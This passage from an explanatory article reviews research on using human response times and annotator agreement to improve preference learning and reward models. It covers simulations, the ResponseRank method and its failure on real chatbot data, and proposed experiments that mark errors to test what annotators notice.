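When the learner also sees response times, the near-perfect teacher goes from worst to best, because the learner no longer has to wait for mistakes. But this teacher takes about 80 times as long per answer as the noisiest one, and the total thinking time is the same for all five teachers. The figures also depend on the learner knowing β and being able to subtract the time people spend reading.

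Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, found the same pattern in simulations. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. The researchers also fitted the model to people in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated a learner trying to find each person's favorite option within a time limit. In all three, the learner made fewer errors when it used response times. Not knowing the reading time made little difference, but the researchers warn that crowdworkers' attention may wander.

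Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with a training loss that tolerates small errors in predicted response times. On about 500,000 text-to-image examples, their method estimated rewards more accurately than a method using choices alone, but both the choices and the response times were simulated.

Response times could also help with pooled answers. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous choices can't always reveal which response has the higher average reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can, even if each person answers only once. Its method gives quick answers more weight, so someone who instantly rejects an offensive response counts for more than someone who hesitates between two acceptable ones.

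The researchers tested this on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They wanted to estimate how much people care, on average, about the amount and the delay. The estimate from choices alone pointed 6 to 7 degrees away from the target, and the estimate that also used response times was off by about 4 degrees. The target was also an estimate, which they got by fitting each person's choices separately.

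The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and therefore the same β. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* makes the same assumption. It proves that a model can't always adapt to a new person's rewards from choices alone, but can with response times as well. In the tilted-bar experiment, however, the most sensitive person's β was six times the least sensitive person's. If boundaries differ, a quick answer may come from a hasty person instead of a strong preference.

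*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest, which avoids comparing different people's speeds. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster answers. With simulated response times, it matched the usual method using 61% to 83% as much data.

The method failed with real response times from MultiPref, a set of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The researchers found that the times were not a useful sign of how strong a preference was, and suggest that this was because annotators also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices. Reading long responses probably adds further noise. The best evidence for using response times therefore comes from simulations and from quick, simple choices, rather than from tasks like comparing chatbots.

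Agreement between annotators worked better on the same data. When comparisons were ranked by how many of four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement also only summarizes the answers, so it can't show whether annotators split because the choice was close or because a difference went unnoticed.

### Making the difference easier to see

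Some even splits come from people who have no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers by checking two datasets for inconsistent annotators. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about whether content was harmful. Inconsistency may show that a person is guessing, but not whether they missed a difference or there was none to notice.

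A more direct test is to change how much people notice. Xing recommends experiments that vary the time, information and AI assistance annotators have. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses, one of which contains a false date. A developer could show the same pair to a new group with the date marked as wrong. If 90% of the new group choose the response without the false date, the first group had probably missed the error. If the new group still splits evenly, the error probably doesn't matter to them.

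The mark could also make the other response the default choice, because people may avoid any response that someone has criticized. To measure that effect, the developer could show a third group the same response with a harmless detail marked.
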